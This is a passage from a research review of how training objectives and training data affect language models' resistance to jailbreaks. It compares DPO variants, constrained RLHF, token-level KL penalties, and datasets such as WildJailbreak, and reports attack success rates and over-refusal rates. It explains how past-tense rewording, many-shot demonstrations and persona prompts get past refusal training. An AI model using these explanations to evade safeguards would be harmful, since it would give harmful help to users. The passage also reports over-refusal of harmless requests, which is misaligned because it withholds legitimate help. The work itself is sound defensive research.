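If the added sentence lowers the reference model's harmful share from 0.3 to 0.1, the best policy's share falls from 0.055 to 0.015 at $\Delta=1$ and $\beta=0.5$. At $\Delta=0$ it falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so the change helps even when the reward model scores harmful and harmless responses equally. However, it can help only on prompts that somebody has marked as harmful.

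Su and colleagues argue that the new reference can give some harmful answers zero probability, but in a real language model it only makes them rarer.

They ran their experiments with the DPO version, E-DPO, which puts $x_s$ into the two reference probabilities of the DPO loss. A little algebra shows what this does. With $m$ as the usual DPO margin, the loss on one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\delta)\big),\qquad \delta=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

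The reference model is frozen, so $\delta$ is a fixed number for each pair. If the added sentence makes the preferred, safe response more likely and the harmful one less likely, $\delta$ is positive. The model then has to separate the two responses by $\delta$ more to reach the same loss, so the gradient fades later than in plain DPO. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=10$, a pair's weight starts at 0.73 instead of 0.5, and at a margin of 10 it is still 0.5, compared with 0.27 in plain DPO. If the annotators preferred the more harmful response, $\delta$ is negative, and the loss pushes the model towards that response less strongly.

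The two methods were compared on the same preference pairs, starting from the same public SFT model. The attack success rates are averages over plain requests and ten kinds of attack, on the requests in HarmBench, a standard test of jailbreak resistance, and on 100 requests from AdvBench:

| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.47% | 40.09% |
| DPO | 42.00% | 28.40% |
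| E-DPO, main prefix | 36.95% | 20.89% |
| E-DPO, average of four prefixes | 39.49% | 25.32% |
| E-DPO, main prefix on every prompt | 43.27% | 31.54% |

E-DPO resisted every HarmBench attack better than DPO did, including GCG, which succeeded 47.5% of the time against E-DPO and 53.0% against DPO. On a standard test of conversation, E-DPO scored 6.6, slightly below DPO's 6.8 but above the starting model's 6.3. These results use the best of the four prefixes that Su and colleagues tried, though, and averaging over all four roughly halves the gain in safety. When they trained only a small set of added weights, the gain was 1.7 points on HarmBench and 3.3 on AdvBench.

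The last row of the table complicates the case against the KL term. In that row, the reference model received the prefix on harmless prompts too, and the result was worse than plain DPO. Both versions treated harmful prompts the same way, so either the extra margins on harmless prompts undid the gain or the two training runs differed by chance. The other three prefixes also did worse than plain DPO on AdvBench, and two of them did worse on HarmBench. A different prefix, which asked for a response that was both safe and helpful, did improve safety when it was added to every prompt.

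In the successful version, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored each prompt for harmfulness to decide which ones got the prefix. E-DPO therefore changes the loss but also uses information that the original preference pairs did not contain.

### How much blame the remaining failures leave

E-DPO removed about 12% of DPO's attack success rate on HarmBench and 26% on AdvBench. The KL term may cause more of the problem than these reductions suggest, because E-DPO keeps the term and changes only its reference model, and the new reference may not be very safe. When Su and colleagues put a standard system prompt in front of the starting model at test time, its attack success rate on HarmBench fell only from 44.47% to 39.28%. If E-DPO's training prefix had a similar effect, the new reference was only slightly safer than the old one.

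The same system prompt lowered the DPO model's rate from 42.00% to 35.80%, a slightly larger drop than E-DPO training produced. Combining the prompt with E-DPO lowered the rate to 30.70%.

The preference pairs may also be at fault. Plain DPO lowered the HarmBench rate by only 2.5 points, and the E-DPO model still answered 23.5% of HarmBench requests harmfully with no attack. Pairs that taught refusal well should have done better on plain requests, unless $\beta$ was too high for them to have much effect. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the pairs fixed, using a reference model that almost always refuses harmful prompts, and repeating the run at several values of $\beta$. If the ASR stayed near 37%, the KL term would explain little of it.

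### Limiting average harm

A developer can also change how the objective counts harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, originally wanted every reply to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero, the boundary between safe and harmful replies. They found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and settled for the limit on average cost. In training, this becomes

$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big],$$

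where $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the average cost plus a constant that sets how strict the limit is. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average is over the limit and falls when it is under.

Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive multiplier with a fixed weight $\nu$ on the cost, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. High and low weights each improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but still did worse than the adaptive multiplier. This is evidence that the objective matters, since the form of the penalty changed while the reward and cost models did not. Their best-known result, a fall in the share of harmful replies from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds, is harder to attribute to the objective because, from the second round onwards, they also attacked the model by hand and added the prompts that exposed new weaknesses.

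If a model writes two replies with costs of −3 and +2, the average cost is −0.5, which satisfies the constraint even though the second reply is unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. A model can even satisfy the constraint by making a polite refusal more polite, if the cost model gives the more polite version a lower cost.

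Their method, RePO, replaces each reply's cost $c$ with $\max(c,0)$ before averaging, so a safe reply earns no credit to offset an unsafe one. The objective becomes

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\max(c(x,y),0)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big],$$

and $\lambda$ keeps rising, up to a cap, as long as any sampled reply is unsafe. Safe replies are trained only for helpfulness.

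The method CS-RLHF, from Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also uses a rectified penalty, but takes the average first. With $d$ as the limit, the penalty is $\lambda\max(\mathbb{E}[c]-d,\,0)$, and $\lambda$ is fixed. The methods treat the two replies differently:

| Penalty | Safety term for costs of −3 and +2 (limit 0) | Pressure on the unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
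| Fixed weight on cost | $-0.5\,\nu$ | Constant |
| Safe RLHF | $-0.5\,\lambda$ | Fades as $\lambda$ falls |
| CS-RLHF | 0 | None |
| RePO | $\lambda$ | Grows with $\lambda$ |

CS-RLHF limits the damage in another way. Its costs lie between 0 and 1, so a very safe reply can't have a large negative cost. With a limit of 0.1 on the average cost, at most 20% of replies can have a cost of 0.5 or more. One reply in ten could still have the maximum cost if the others had none. Pandit and colleagues considered but rejected penalising each reply separately, because they expected the worst violations to dominate training and make it brittle.

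Their theorem shows why a fixed weight can be enough. A policy that respects the limit incurs no penalty, so the best policy will break the limit only if the extra reward is at least as large as the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $\lambda$ is at least $R/\varepsilon$, the average cost can exceed the limit by no more than $\varepsilon$. With $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a $\lambda$ of 100 is enough. The theorem as printed allows rewards from $-R$ to $R$, for which the same argument requires twice that weight. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best policy, and it covers only the average over training prompts, so it does not extend to new jailbreaks.

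### Does the form of the penalty matter in practice?

Peng and colleagues first showed that compensation happens in training. They started from a model whose average cost was already under the limit although nearly half its replies were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make it safer, while training with the rectified penalty reduced the number of unsafe replies.

They then compared complete training runs, using the same reward and cost models for both methods. These are the shares of replies judged unsafe:

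| Model and judge | Before | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B, cost model | 56.0% | 9.4% | 3.9% |
| Alpaca 7B, GPT-4 | 76.3% | 48.8% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, cost model | 58.4% | 23.3% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-4 | 78.0% | 54.1% | 31.4% |

The cost model's figures probably overstate safety, since both methods trained against that model. GPT-4 judged replies to a different mix of prompts and found many more of them unsafe, but it also favored RePO by more than 20 points on each model tested.

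Some of RePO's gain may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape, because $\lambda$ can fall in Safe RLHF but never in RePO. On Llama, RePO also had a much lower average cost (−12.43 against −6.92 for Safe RLHF). The Alpaca result is better evidence that the shape matters, because the average costs were close (−13.85 for RePO and −12.50 for Safe RLHF), yet the cost model classed fewer than half as many of RePO's replies as unsafe. But the Safe RLHF team had published its own trained Alpaca model, so the two Alpaca runs may differ in more than the penalty. RePO scored higher on helpfulness with both models, so blanket refusal is unlikely to explain the gain.

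Chittepu and colleagues found smaller differences when they compared Safe RLHF with their own method, which places conditions on the whole cost distribution. They tested both on Qwen2.5 3B with the same reward and cost models. The SFT model gave safe replies 55% of the time, and Safe RLHF raised that to 93%. The version of their method that counts only the highest costs (CVaR) reached 97%, but the version that counts all costs equally reached 92%, with a standard deviation of 5 points over three runs.

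Their formula may explain the difference. It ranks each model's replies by cost, compares the trained model with the reference model at each rank, and averages the improvements, counting any rank where the trained model is worse as zero. If the lower-cost half of the replies improve by 20 points and the higher-cost half don't improve at all, the result is 10, which is what the researchers required. Large improvements among safe replies can therefore make up for a lack of improvement among unsafe ones. The CVaR version avoids this by ignoring the lower-cost replies. Compared with Safe RLHF, it lowered the worst costs but had a higher average cost and less helpful replies.

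On HarmBench requests, which were not used in training, GPT-4o mini judged the CVaR version's reply less harmful than Safe RLHF's 28.6% of the time and more harmful 24.9% of the time. The rest were ties. The standard deviations were about 7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. A version with a smoother emphasis on high costs did better, with replies judged less harmful than Safe RLHF's 28.0% of the time and more harmful 19.9% of the time. In this experiment, having a safety penalty mattered far more than its exact form.

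*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses another weakness of Safe RLHF, its lack of a formal guarantee that the trained model meets the safety constraint. However high the confidence, a guarantee about the average still allows safe replies to offset unsafe ones.

Only the CS-RLHF study tested these penalties on a separate set of jailbreak prompts. CS-RLHF responded safely to 106 of 120 unseen prompts, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. This gap can't be attributed to the change of penalty alone, because Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model, trained the new one on 2,500 labelled examples that included jailbreaks, and used it to judge the results.

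The RePO paper has stronger evidence about the cost model than about the penalty. Safe RLHF's cost model and the new one both labelled Safe RLHF's replies to 1,000 prompts. The older model marked only 94 as safe, often because it labelled harmless replies unsafe when they contained alarming words. The new one marked 786 as safe, and human experts agreed in 714 of those cases. A penalty based on the older model's scores punishes safe answers, whichever formula it uses. The opposite error matters more for jailbreaks. If the cost model wrongly scores a disguised harmful reply as safe, with a cost of −3, RePO applies no penalty, and Safe RLHF's average constraint lets that score offset other unsafe replies.

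### KL terms on individual tokens

A KL term can also protect safety when the reference model is safer than the model being trained, as is usually the case when a customer fine-tunes a finished chat model. The very weak KL term in *Objective Matters* gave no clear protection in this setting. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) developed a more selective version, PACT, in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*.

To find tokens that produce refusals, they first compared Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with its base model on safe replies to harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, such as "cannot" and "provide". Raising the scores of those tokens throughout the base model's replies cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas doing the same with random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. Banning the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%. Boosting them is therefore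 enough to produce refusals, but the model's remaining safety does not depend entirely on them.

PACT adds a KL term to the SFT loss. The term covers only these tokens and gives more weight to those that safety training changed most, so the rest of the vocabulary stays free to adapt to the new task. If a training example contains a harmful answer, the frozen reference model's predictions partway through that answer may already have drifted towards complying. Wang and colleagues therefore mix those predictions with ones the reference model makes without the user's prompt. The influence of these prompt-free predictions fades later in the reply.

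They tested each addition on a news classification task, with AdvBench data making up 10% of the 5,000 training examples. The training examples stayed the same in every row:

| Loss | Accuracy on the task | ASR on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| With KL term on all tokens | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| KL term on safety tokens only | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| With token weights | 89.2% | 51.5% |
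| With prompt-free reference | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| With fading (full PACT) | 89.1% | 13.5% |

This is some of the clearest evidence that the form of an objective can matter, because the attack success rate fell by more than 80 points with the same training text and almost no loss of accuracy. The largest drop came from changing the reference model's input. E-DPO also changes this input, by adding a safety sentence to the reference model's prompt, but the effect is much smaller.

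The data had an equally large effect. With no harmful examples in the training set, plain SFT gave an ASR of 8.0% and PACT gave 6.0%. Either changing the loss or removing the harmful examples was therefore enough to prevent nearly all the damage, and doing both added little. The interaction $I$ defined earlier is −79.5 points for these four rates, because each change prevents most of the damage that the other would have prevented.

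The protection varied with the task and model. Under the same share of harmful data, PACT lowered the HarmBench rate from 94.5% to 29.5% for Qwen trained on school mathematics, and from 87.0% to zero for Llama 3.1 8B. These experiments test whether a model keeps refusals it has already learned when training directly teaches it to comply. They do not show that a token-level KL term would help a model refuse a disguised request that its original safety training missed. The reference model may also comply with such a request, and the KL term would then preserve that behavior.

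## Widening the training data while the loss stays fixed

When safety training misses a way of disguising harmful requests, the direct remedy is to add examples of it, and this usually works. It is harder to tell whether the added examples protect against other attacks. If they don't, developers have to collect examples of every kind of attack and will always be behind the attackers.

### A gap in the past tense

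Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a very small change in wording. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did the same thing in the past, with up to 20 attempts per request. GPT-4o answered 1% of the requests when they were asked directly and 88% when they were reworded. The rate rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B. The 20 attempts explain part of the increase, but a single rewording still worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time. GPT-4 judged which attacks succeeded, and the rate for GPT-4o was 65% instead of 88% when Llama 3 70B was the judge.

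On most of the models, the attack almost always worked for requests about hacking and fraud. It worked less often for harassment, disinformation and adult content, probably because those requests contain more words that identify them as harmful.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They trained it on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal, and tested it on the other 50. Between runs, they changed only the number of ordinary conversations mixed in with these examples.

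| Ordinary conversations | Refusals as share of data | ASR, past tense | Harmless borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| About 19,300 | 2% | 24% | 6% |
| About 7,500 | 5% | 0% | 22% |
| About 3,500 | 10% | 2% | 32% |
| About 900 | 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples can therefore close this gap, and the protection extends to requests outside the training set. The experiment didn't test the repaired model on other disguises, so it doesn't show whether the protection extends to them.

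Part of the improvement comes from increasing the share of refusals in the training data rather than adding new ones. The ASR fell from 24% to 0% when the same refusals were mixed with fewer ordinary conversations, but over-refusal rose from 6% to 22%. The earlier drop from 74% to 24% is better evidence for the data view, since over-refusal rose by only 3 points. A control run with 394 extra refusals of present-tense requests would have strengthened that evidence, because some of the drop may come from extra refusals of any kind.

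Andriushchenko and Flammarion think past-tense rewordings work mainly because refusal data contain few past-tense requests. Future-tense rewordings worked less well, with an attack success rate of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps because refusal data contain more requests about future or hypothetical events. But models may also treat questions about history as less dangerous than questions about plans, which would be an error about what counts as harmful. Training on past-tense refusals can correct that error for historical questions, but it could recur when a request is given any other innocent-sounding purpose.

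Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite work by Li and colleagues and by Dang and colleagues in which preference training in English carried over to other languages. They suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but has to represent different tenses differently, though they did not measure this. The transfer is incomplete, because translated requests still got through in several of the comparisons described earlier, and languages with little online text are a standard example of mismatched generalisation. If they are right, a developer can't choose new training examples by how different they look to a person. An Italian translation of an English request looks much less like the original than a past-tense version does, but the past-tense version may differ more in how the model represents it.

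### More kinds of attack or more examples?

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the variety of the data from its volume. Their dataset, Egida, takes 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics and disguises them in 20 styles. They used it to give four finished chat models an extra round of DPO. The preferred responses were safe answers written by unrelated models, and the rejected ones were unsafe answers from the model being trained.

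The training styles included the past tense, nested fiction, and requests hidden in Python or LaTeX. The main test used topics and styles absent from training. The test styles were "DAN" persona prompts, seven templates from the FuzzLLM tool, and a classroom scene.

Training on all the available pairs (2,153 to 6,410, depending on the model) lowered the ASR on these unseen attacks by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, except on Qwen 2.5 7B, where it was roughly proportional to the number of pairs. Llama 3.1 8B became safer than Qwen 2.5 72B, a model nine times its size, after training on only 1,000 pairs. The results depended heavily on the starting model, as they did in the comparisons of losses.

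Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then varied the number of attack styles from 1 to 12 and the number of topics from 1 to 6. More variety lowered the ASR in some cases, but not significantly, and the volume of data had a stronger effect. This fits poorly with the view that a model learns to refuse only the kinds of request it has seen. If that view were true, training on one style should have done little to lower the ASR on nine unseen styles.

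The result is weaker than it sounds. Meta and Alibaba had already trained these models to refuse, probably on many kinds of attack, so even the runs that added one style were probably not limited to that style. The unseen styles were also fairly close to the training styles. The classroom scene and the Python and LaTeX disguises all come from the same attack method, ReNeLLM, and none of the test styles was a cipher, an optimised string or a long conversation. The judge agreed with human labels about 78% of the time, which is about as often as the human labellers agreed with each other (75%), but that much disagreement could easily hide a small effect of variety.

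Adding more pairs also increased over-refusal in some models more than in others. It stayed roughly stable for three of the models, but Llama 3.1 70B refused over 20% of harmless requests after close to 4,000 pairs. In further runs with pairs from other datasets, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of harmless requests after 50,000 pairs, and up to 70% on a harder set. Qwen 2.5 72B hardly changed even with 100,000 pairs.

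*AttentionSwitch*, a defence that learns which of a model's attention heads to strengthen or weaken, depends even less on variety. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) compares versions trained on different harmful examples with the same settings. The version trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, and the version also trained on human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes rejected 96.6%. Over-refusal was about 10% in both. This may be because rescaling a few heads leaves little room to memorise particular disguises, so training can do little more than amplify a refusal mechanism the model already has. Ordinary fine-tuning can change far more of the model, so its results may not follow the same pattern.

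### New attacks made from old parts

If most new jailbreaks recombine familiar tactics, a developer only has to cover those tactics and enough of their combinations in the training data, rather than predict each attack. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) tests this idea with tactics that ordinary users invented. The researchers used GPT-4 to help search two large collections of chatbot conversations and found about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics, which they grouped into 5,688 clusters. A language model then rewrote plain harmful requests using several tactics at once.

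On GPT-4, these recombinations succeeded for 79.9% of requests, about the same as PAIR's 78.6%. The gap was wider when each method had to find several different successful attacks per request. Averaged over targets of one to five distinct attacks within 30 tries, the recombinations succeeded 60.1% of the time and PAIR 44.9%. Old parts are evidently enough to make new attacks, although this doesn't prove that every new attack is made from them.

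The team also used the method to build a training set, WildJailbreak. It contains plain and disguised requests, and both kinds include harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a pretrained model with no safety training, on general instructions plus different parts of the set. They used the same SFT loss throughout.

| Safety data added | ASR: plain requests | ASR: DAN personas | ASR: recombined tactics | Disguised harmless requests refused |
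|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public datasets | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| Plain half only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Disguised half only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The older public datasets included prompts from the DAN collection. Training on them lowered the success rate of DAN personas by 39 points but had almost no effect on other attacks, which fits the claim that added examples protect only against the attacks they contain. WildJailbreak did better against the same personas, even though its researchers mined their tactics from chat logs instead of training on that collection. The comparison makes WildJailbreak look somewhat better than it should. The researchers suspect that the older datasets' responses, written to show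 relative preferences, made poor targets for SFT. Users of the logged chatbots had also probably pasted in DAN prompts, so the personas were not an entirely new family of attacks for WildJailbreak.

Training on plain refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests but did little against disguised ones, where recombined tactics still worked 57.5% of the time. The opposite happened with *AttentionSwitch*. The starting model may explain much of the difference, since Llama 2 7B had no earlier safety training to amplify.

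Adding harmless examples to the disguised harmful requests lowered over-refusal, as expected, but surprisingly it also lowered the success rate of DAN personas from 44.3% to 16.0%. A model trained only on disguised harmful requests can learn to refuse any prompt that looks like them, and the one tested here refused more than half of the harmless lookalikes. It could still miss personas that look different. When harmless prompts use the same disguises, the model has to judge the request itself, which should generalize better to unfamiliar personas. This explanation is only an inference from the table, and adding the harmless examples also made the training set larger.

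It also conflicts with the advice of Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues not to mix safe requests into the training data. They used DPO instead of SFT, on models that could already answer harmless requests, so the best mixture may depend on the stage of training.

There is encouraging evidence that the model's resistance carries over to new combinations of tactics. The 5,688 tactics form about 16 million pairs alone, and the model was trained on only 50,000 disguised harmful requests, yet attacks using new combinations succeeded only 1.7% of the time. However, the test requests came from the same pipeline as the training requests and may share patterns of phrasing that a real attacker's prompts would lack.

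*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) tests this with attacks from other pipelines. Its models draft an answer and check its safety before replying. A version trained on 63,000 WildJailbreak requests resisted several attacks better than ordinary SFT on all 262,000 examples did, so changing the content of the responses mattered more than the number of prompts. Adding three kinds of jailbreak to the training data then improved resistance to TAP and ReNeLLM, two methods absent from that data. The ReNeLLM result is more convincing because TAP is closely related to PAIR, one of the three added kinds.

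Attackers can study the same literature as defenders. For *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, researchers had GPT-4o extract ideas from published jailbreak papers and used them to start training an attacking model. After one round, the attacking model's single-turn attacks succeeded 73% of the time against a model defended by circuit breaking, so familiar ideas were enough to beat a defence that did not depend on listing attacks.

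### Many-shot attacks and the slope that training did not change

Many-shot jailbreaking is the clearest case of an attack that survives training on examples of itself. Its demonstrations are invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the real question comes last. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that the attack failed on Claude 2.0 with 5 exchanges and worked consistently with 256. Over a wide range, the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer after $n$ exchanges followed a power law:

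$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ exchanges})\big]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K.$$

A lower value means that the harmful answer is more likely. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. $C$ sets the starting height of the line, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls. To bring the value down to some level $L$, the attacker needs

$$n=\Big(\frac{C}{L}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

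exchanges. With $C/L=8$ and $\alpha=0.5$, that is 64. Training that doubles $C$ raises it to 256, which still fits easily into a modern context window. Training that halved $\alpha$ would raise it to 4,096, and an exponent of zero would stop the attack at any length.

Ordinary SFT and RLHF raised $C$ but did not lower $\alpha$. Anil and colleagues then added the attack itself to the training data by using SFT on harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten exchanges. When they tested the model on prompts with up to 30 exchanges, $C$ had risen again, but $\alpha$ was about the same. Reinforcement learning on prompts of up to ten exchanges gave the same result, even when such prompts made up half the mix.

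Anil and colleagues tried two kinds of training, each with and without examples of the attack, and the slope of the power law persisted in all four combinations. The runs were not matched, but their agreement suggests that neither the training objective nor the data explains this weakness well. Similar power laws appeared when models learned harmless tasks from examples in the prompt. The attack may therefore exploit a general ability to learn from context, in which case removing the weakness could damage an ability users want. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the prompt and had steeper slopes.

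Raising $C$ still helps when the context window is limited, but an attacker can undo some of the gain. Adding a forced opening to the exchanges made harmful answers more likely at every length. Translating the exchanges or changing their format also left the slope the same but seemed to strengthen the attack somewhat, perhaps because the new formats were rare in the safety data.

Variety also helped the attackers. Exchanges about discrimination alone did not elicit harmful answers about deception, but a mixture of every topic except deception worked about as well as exchanges about deception itself.

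These experiments used models from 2023 and never tested targeted SFT beyond three times the training length, so they do not rule out that some form of training could change the slope. A reply in a comment thread about *Best of N Jailbreaking*, a related attack, notes that circuit breaking, which changes both loss and data, altered the exponent of that attack's curve "a bit" compared with plain Llama 3.

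### Changing what the responses teach

Besides adding prompts to a dataset, a developer can keep the existing prompts and change the responses, so that a model learns why to refuse or what to do instead.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) trains a model to reason about a written safety policy. In the account by Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI, the developer first adds the policy before each prompt and has a reasoning model work through the policy before answering. A judge model removes unsafe answers. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to give the same reasoning and answer without seeing the policy, a form of context distillation. This stage keeps the usual loss and changes only the target text. A reinforcement learning stage follows, so the complete method also changes the objective.

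OpenAI used the method for its o1 models, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two early ones. Past-tense rewordings succeeded on 84% of requests with o1-mini and 78% with o1-preview, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. These models differ in far more than their safety training, so the small gap is weak evidence about deliberative alignment itself. The o1 models' answers were often vaguer, and Llama 3 70B judged only 50% of the attacks on each model to be successful. The summaries of the models' reasoning are more informative. In successful attacks, they often show the model acknowledging that the request might be harmful and then treating it as acceptable because it was about history. A model that does this has recognised the danger and applied the policy badly, rather than failing to recognise an unfamiliar kind of input. Training on past-tense refusals would fix this only for the excuse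 that a request is about history.

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, starts from deliberative alignment and changes both the target responses and the reward. The new targets include full answers, partial answers limited to a safe level of detail, and refusals that offer alternatives. OpenAI made the change because of a weakness much like the past-tense one. Its o3 model gave a detailed answer to a technical question about pyrotechnics, then refused a request for the same information with more suspicious wording. Training that judges the answer instead of the apparent intent should depend less on wording, because the wording of a question doesn't change how dangerous the answer is. Andriushchenko and Flammarion similarly suggest that rejecting harmful outputs seems easier than covering every input that could lead to them.

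OpenAI did not test the method on a set of jailbreaks, so the argument about wording remains largely untested. In the controlled comparison by Yuan and colleagues, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained one, and found a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe answer to a question about biological risks, the harm was moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two production models differ in many other ways, but an ASR would not capture this lower severity because it counts a vague unsafe answer and a detailed one equally.

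#### Training a model on its own refusals

Consistency training did measure jailbreaks, and it comes closer to a controlled test. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, took harmful requests and disguised each one in several ways, such as role play or burying it in a list of harmless requests. They kept only the cases in which the model refused the plain version but answered the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They then trained on the same kind of pairs in four ways:

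- SFT on the disguised prompt, with the model's own refusal of the plain prompt as the target. They call this bias-augmented consistency training.
- The same SFT loss, with responses written by an older model.
- DPO, with the model's own refusal as the preferred response and its harmful answer as the rejected one.
- A loss on internal activations, with no target text. It makes the activations on the disguised prompt match those on the plain one, over the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

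Two of the test sets measure attack success with a mix of jailbreaks from the training data and new ones. The last column for each model gives the share of disguised harmless requests that the model answered.

| Training | Gemma 3 4B: ClearHarm ASR | Gemma 3 4B: WildGuardTest ASR | Gemma 3 4B: harmless answered | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ClearHarm ASR | Gemini 2.5 Flash: WildGuardTest ASR | Gemini 2.5 Flash: harmless answered |
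|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 51.4% | 98.1% | 67.8% | 47.2% | 98.1% |
| SFT, own refusals | 33.7% | 20.3% | 92.4% | 2.9% | 8.4% | 73.1% |
| SFT, older model's responses | 3.9% | 18.7% | 81.9% | 11.2% | 13.9% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 20.8% | 23.6% | 91.4% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 63.8% |
| Activation matching | 72.4% | 43.2% | 100.0% | 52.2% | 24.0% | 95.2% |

Training on about a thousand disguised prompts with the ordinary SFT loss cut Gemini's ASR on ClearHarm by 65 points. Replacing SFT with DPO barely changed Gemini's ASR but lowered Gemma's by another 13 points. Changing only which model wrote the training responses changed Gemma's ASR by 30 points, but the older model's responses worked less well on Gemini. So the wording of the responses can matter as much as the choice between SFT and DPO, even when the requests are the same.

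Much of this variation reflects caution, since on both models the version of SFT with the lower ASR also answered fewer harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues chose each model from several runs by a score that balanced safety and helpfulness. Some of the other SFT runs on Gemini gained less safety but also lost less helpfulness. The researchers also left out the harmless examples that developers normally mix in. The test set of harmless requests had only 105 prompts, so its figures are uncertain by several points.

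Activation matching shows that a loss can make poor use of good data. It used the same disguised prompts, but Gemini still answered 52.2% of the ClearHarm attacks, although it caused much less over-refusal. The loss does not specify what the model should write, so the comparison changes the target as well as the loss.

The study reports results for seen and unseen jailbreaks together, so it can't show how far these gains extend to new attacks. The method can also only teach a model to treat a disguised request as it treats the plain one. If the model answers the plain request harmfully, the method would teach it to answer the disguised one harmfully too.

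### Filters outside the model

Companies often put filters around a deployed model, so an attack on the product tests both the filters and the model. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the o1 models through OpenAI's interface, input filters blocked on average 78% of present-tense requests and 27% of past-tense ones. The filters therefore account for part of the models' 2% to 3% ASR on direct requests and part of the apparent effect of the past tense, so neither result measures the effect of safety training alone.

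Changes to the prompt cause the same difficulty. Anil and colleagues lowered the success rate of a many-shot attack with 205 exchanges from 61% to 2% by adding warnings before and after the user's text. Adding examples of refusals before the user's text lowered the rate only to 54%. The warnings did not change the model's weights, so anyone testing the product with them in place could wrongly conclude that training had made the model resistant to the attack.

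Filters are often trained models themselves, and wider data do not reliably improve them either. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports tests of guard models, which flag bad behavior by other models. Training the guards on more diverse safety data made them consistently better at detecting scheming, but their detection of other kinds of failure absent from that data improved little or got worse.

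## Adversarial training: changing the loss and the data together

Training on collected jailbreaks depends on attacks that someone has already found. Adversarial training instead searches for new attacks on the current model and repeats the search as the model changes. It has produced some of the largest reductions in attack success, but it usually changes the loss and the inputs together. An ablation by Hu and colleagues comes closest to separating their effects.

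### The inner and outer loops

Let $x$ be a harmful request, $h$ a harmful answer and $r$ a refusal. A typical objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal{N}(x)}\big(\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x')-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x')\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{N}(x)$ is the set of altered versions of the request that the search may try. The inner loop holds the model fixed and looks for the version on which it does worst. The outer loop then changes the weights to make the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely on that version. Most methods add a term that preserves the model's replies to harmless prompts.

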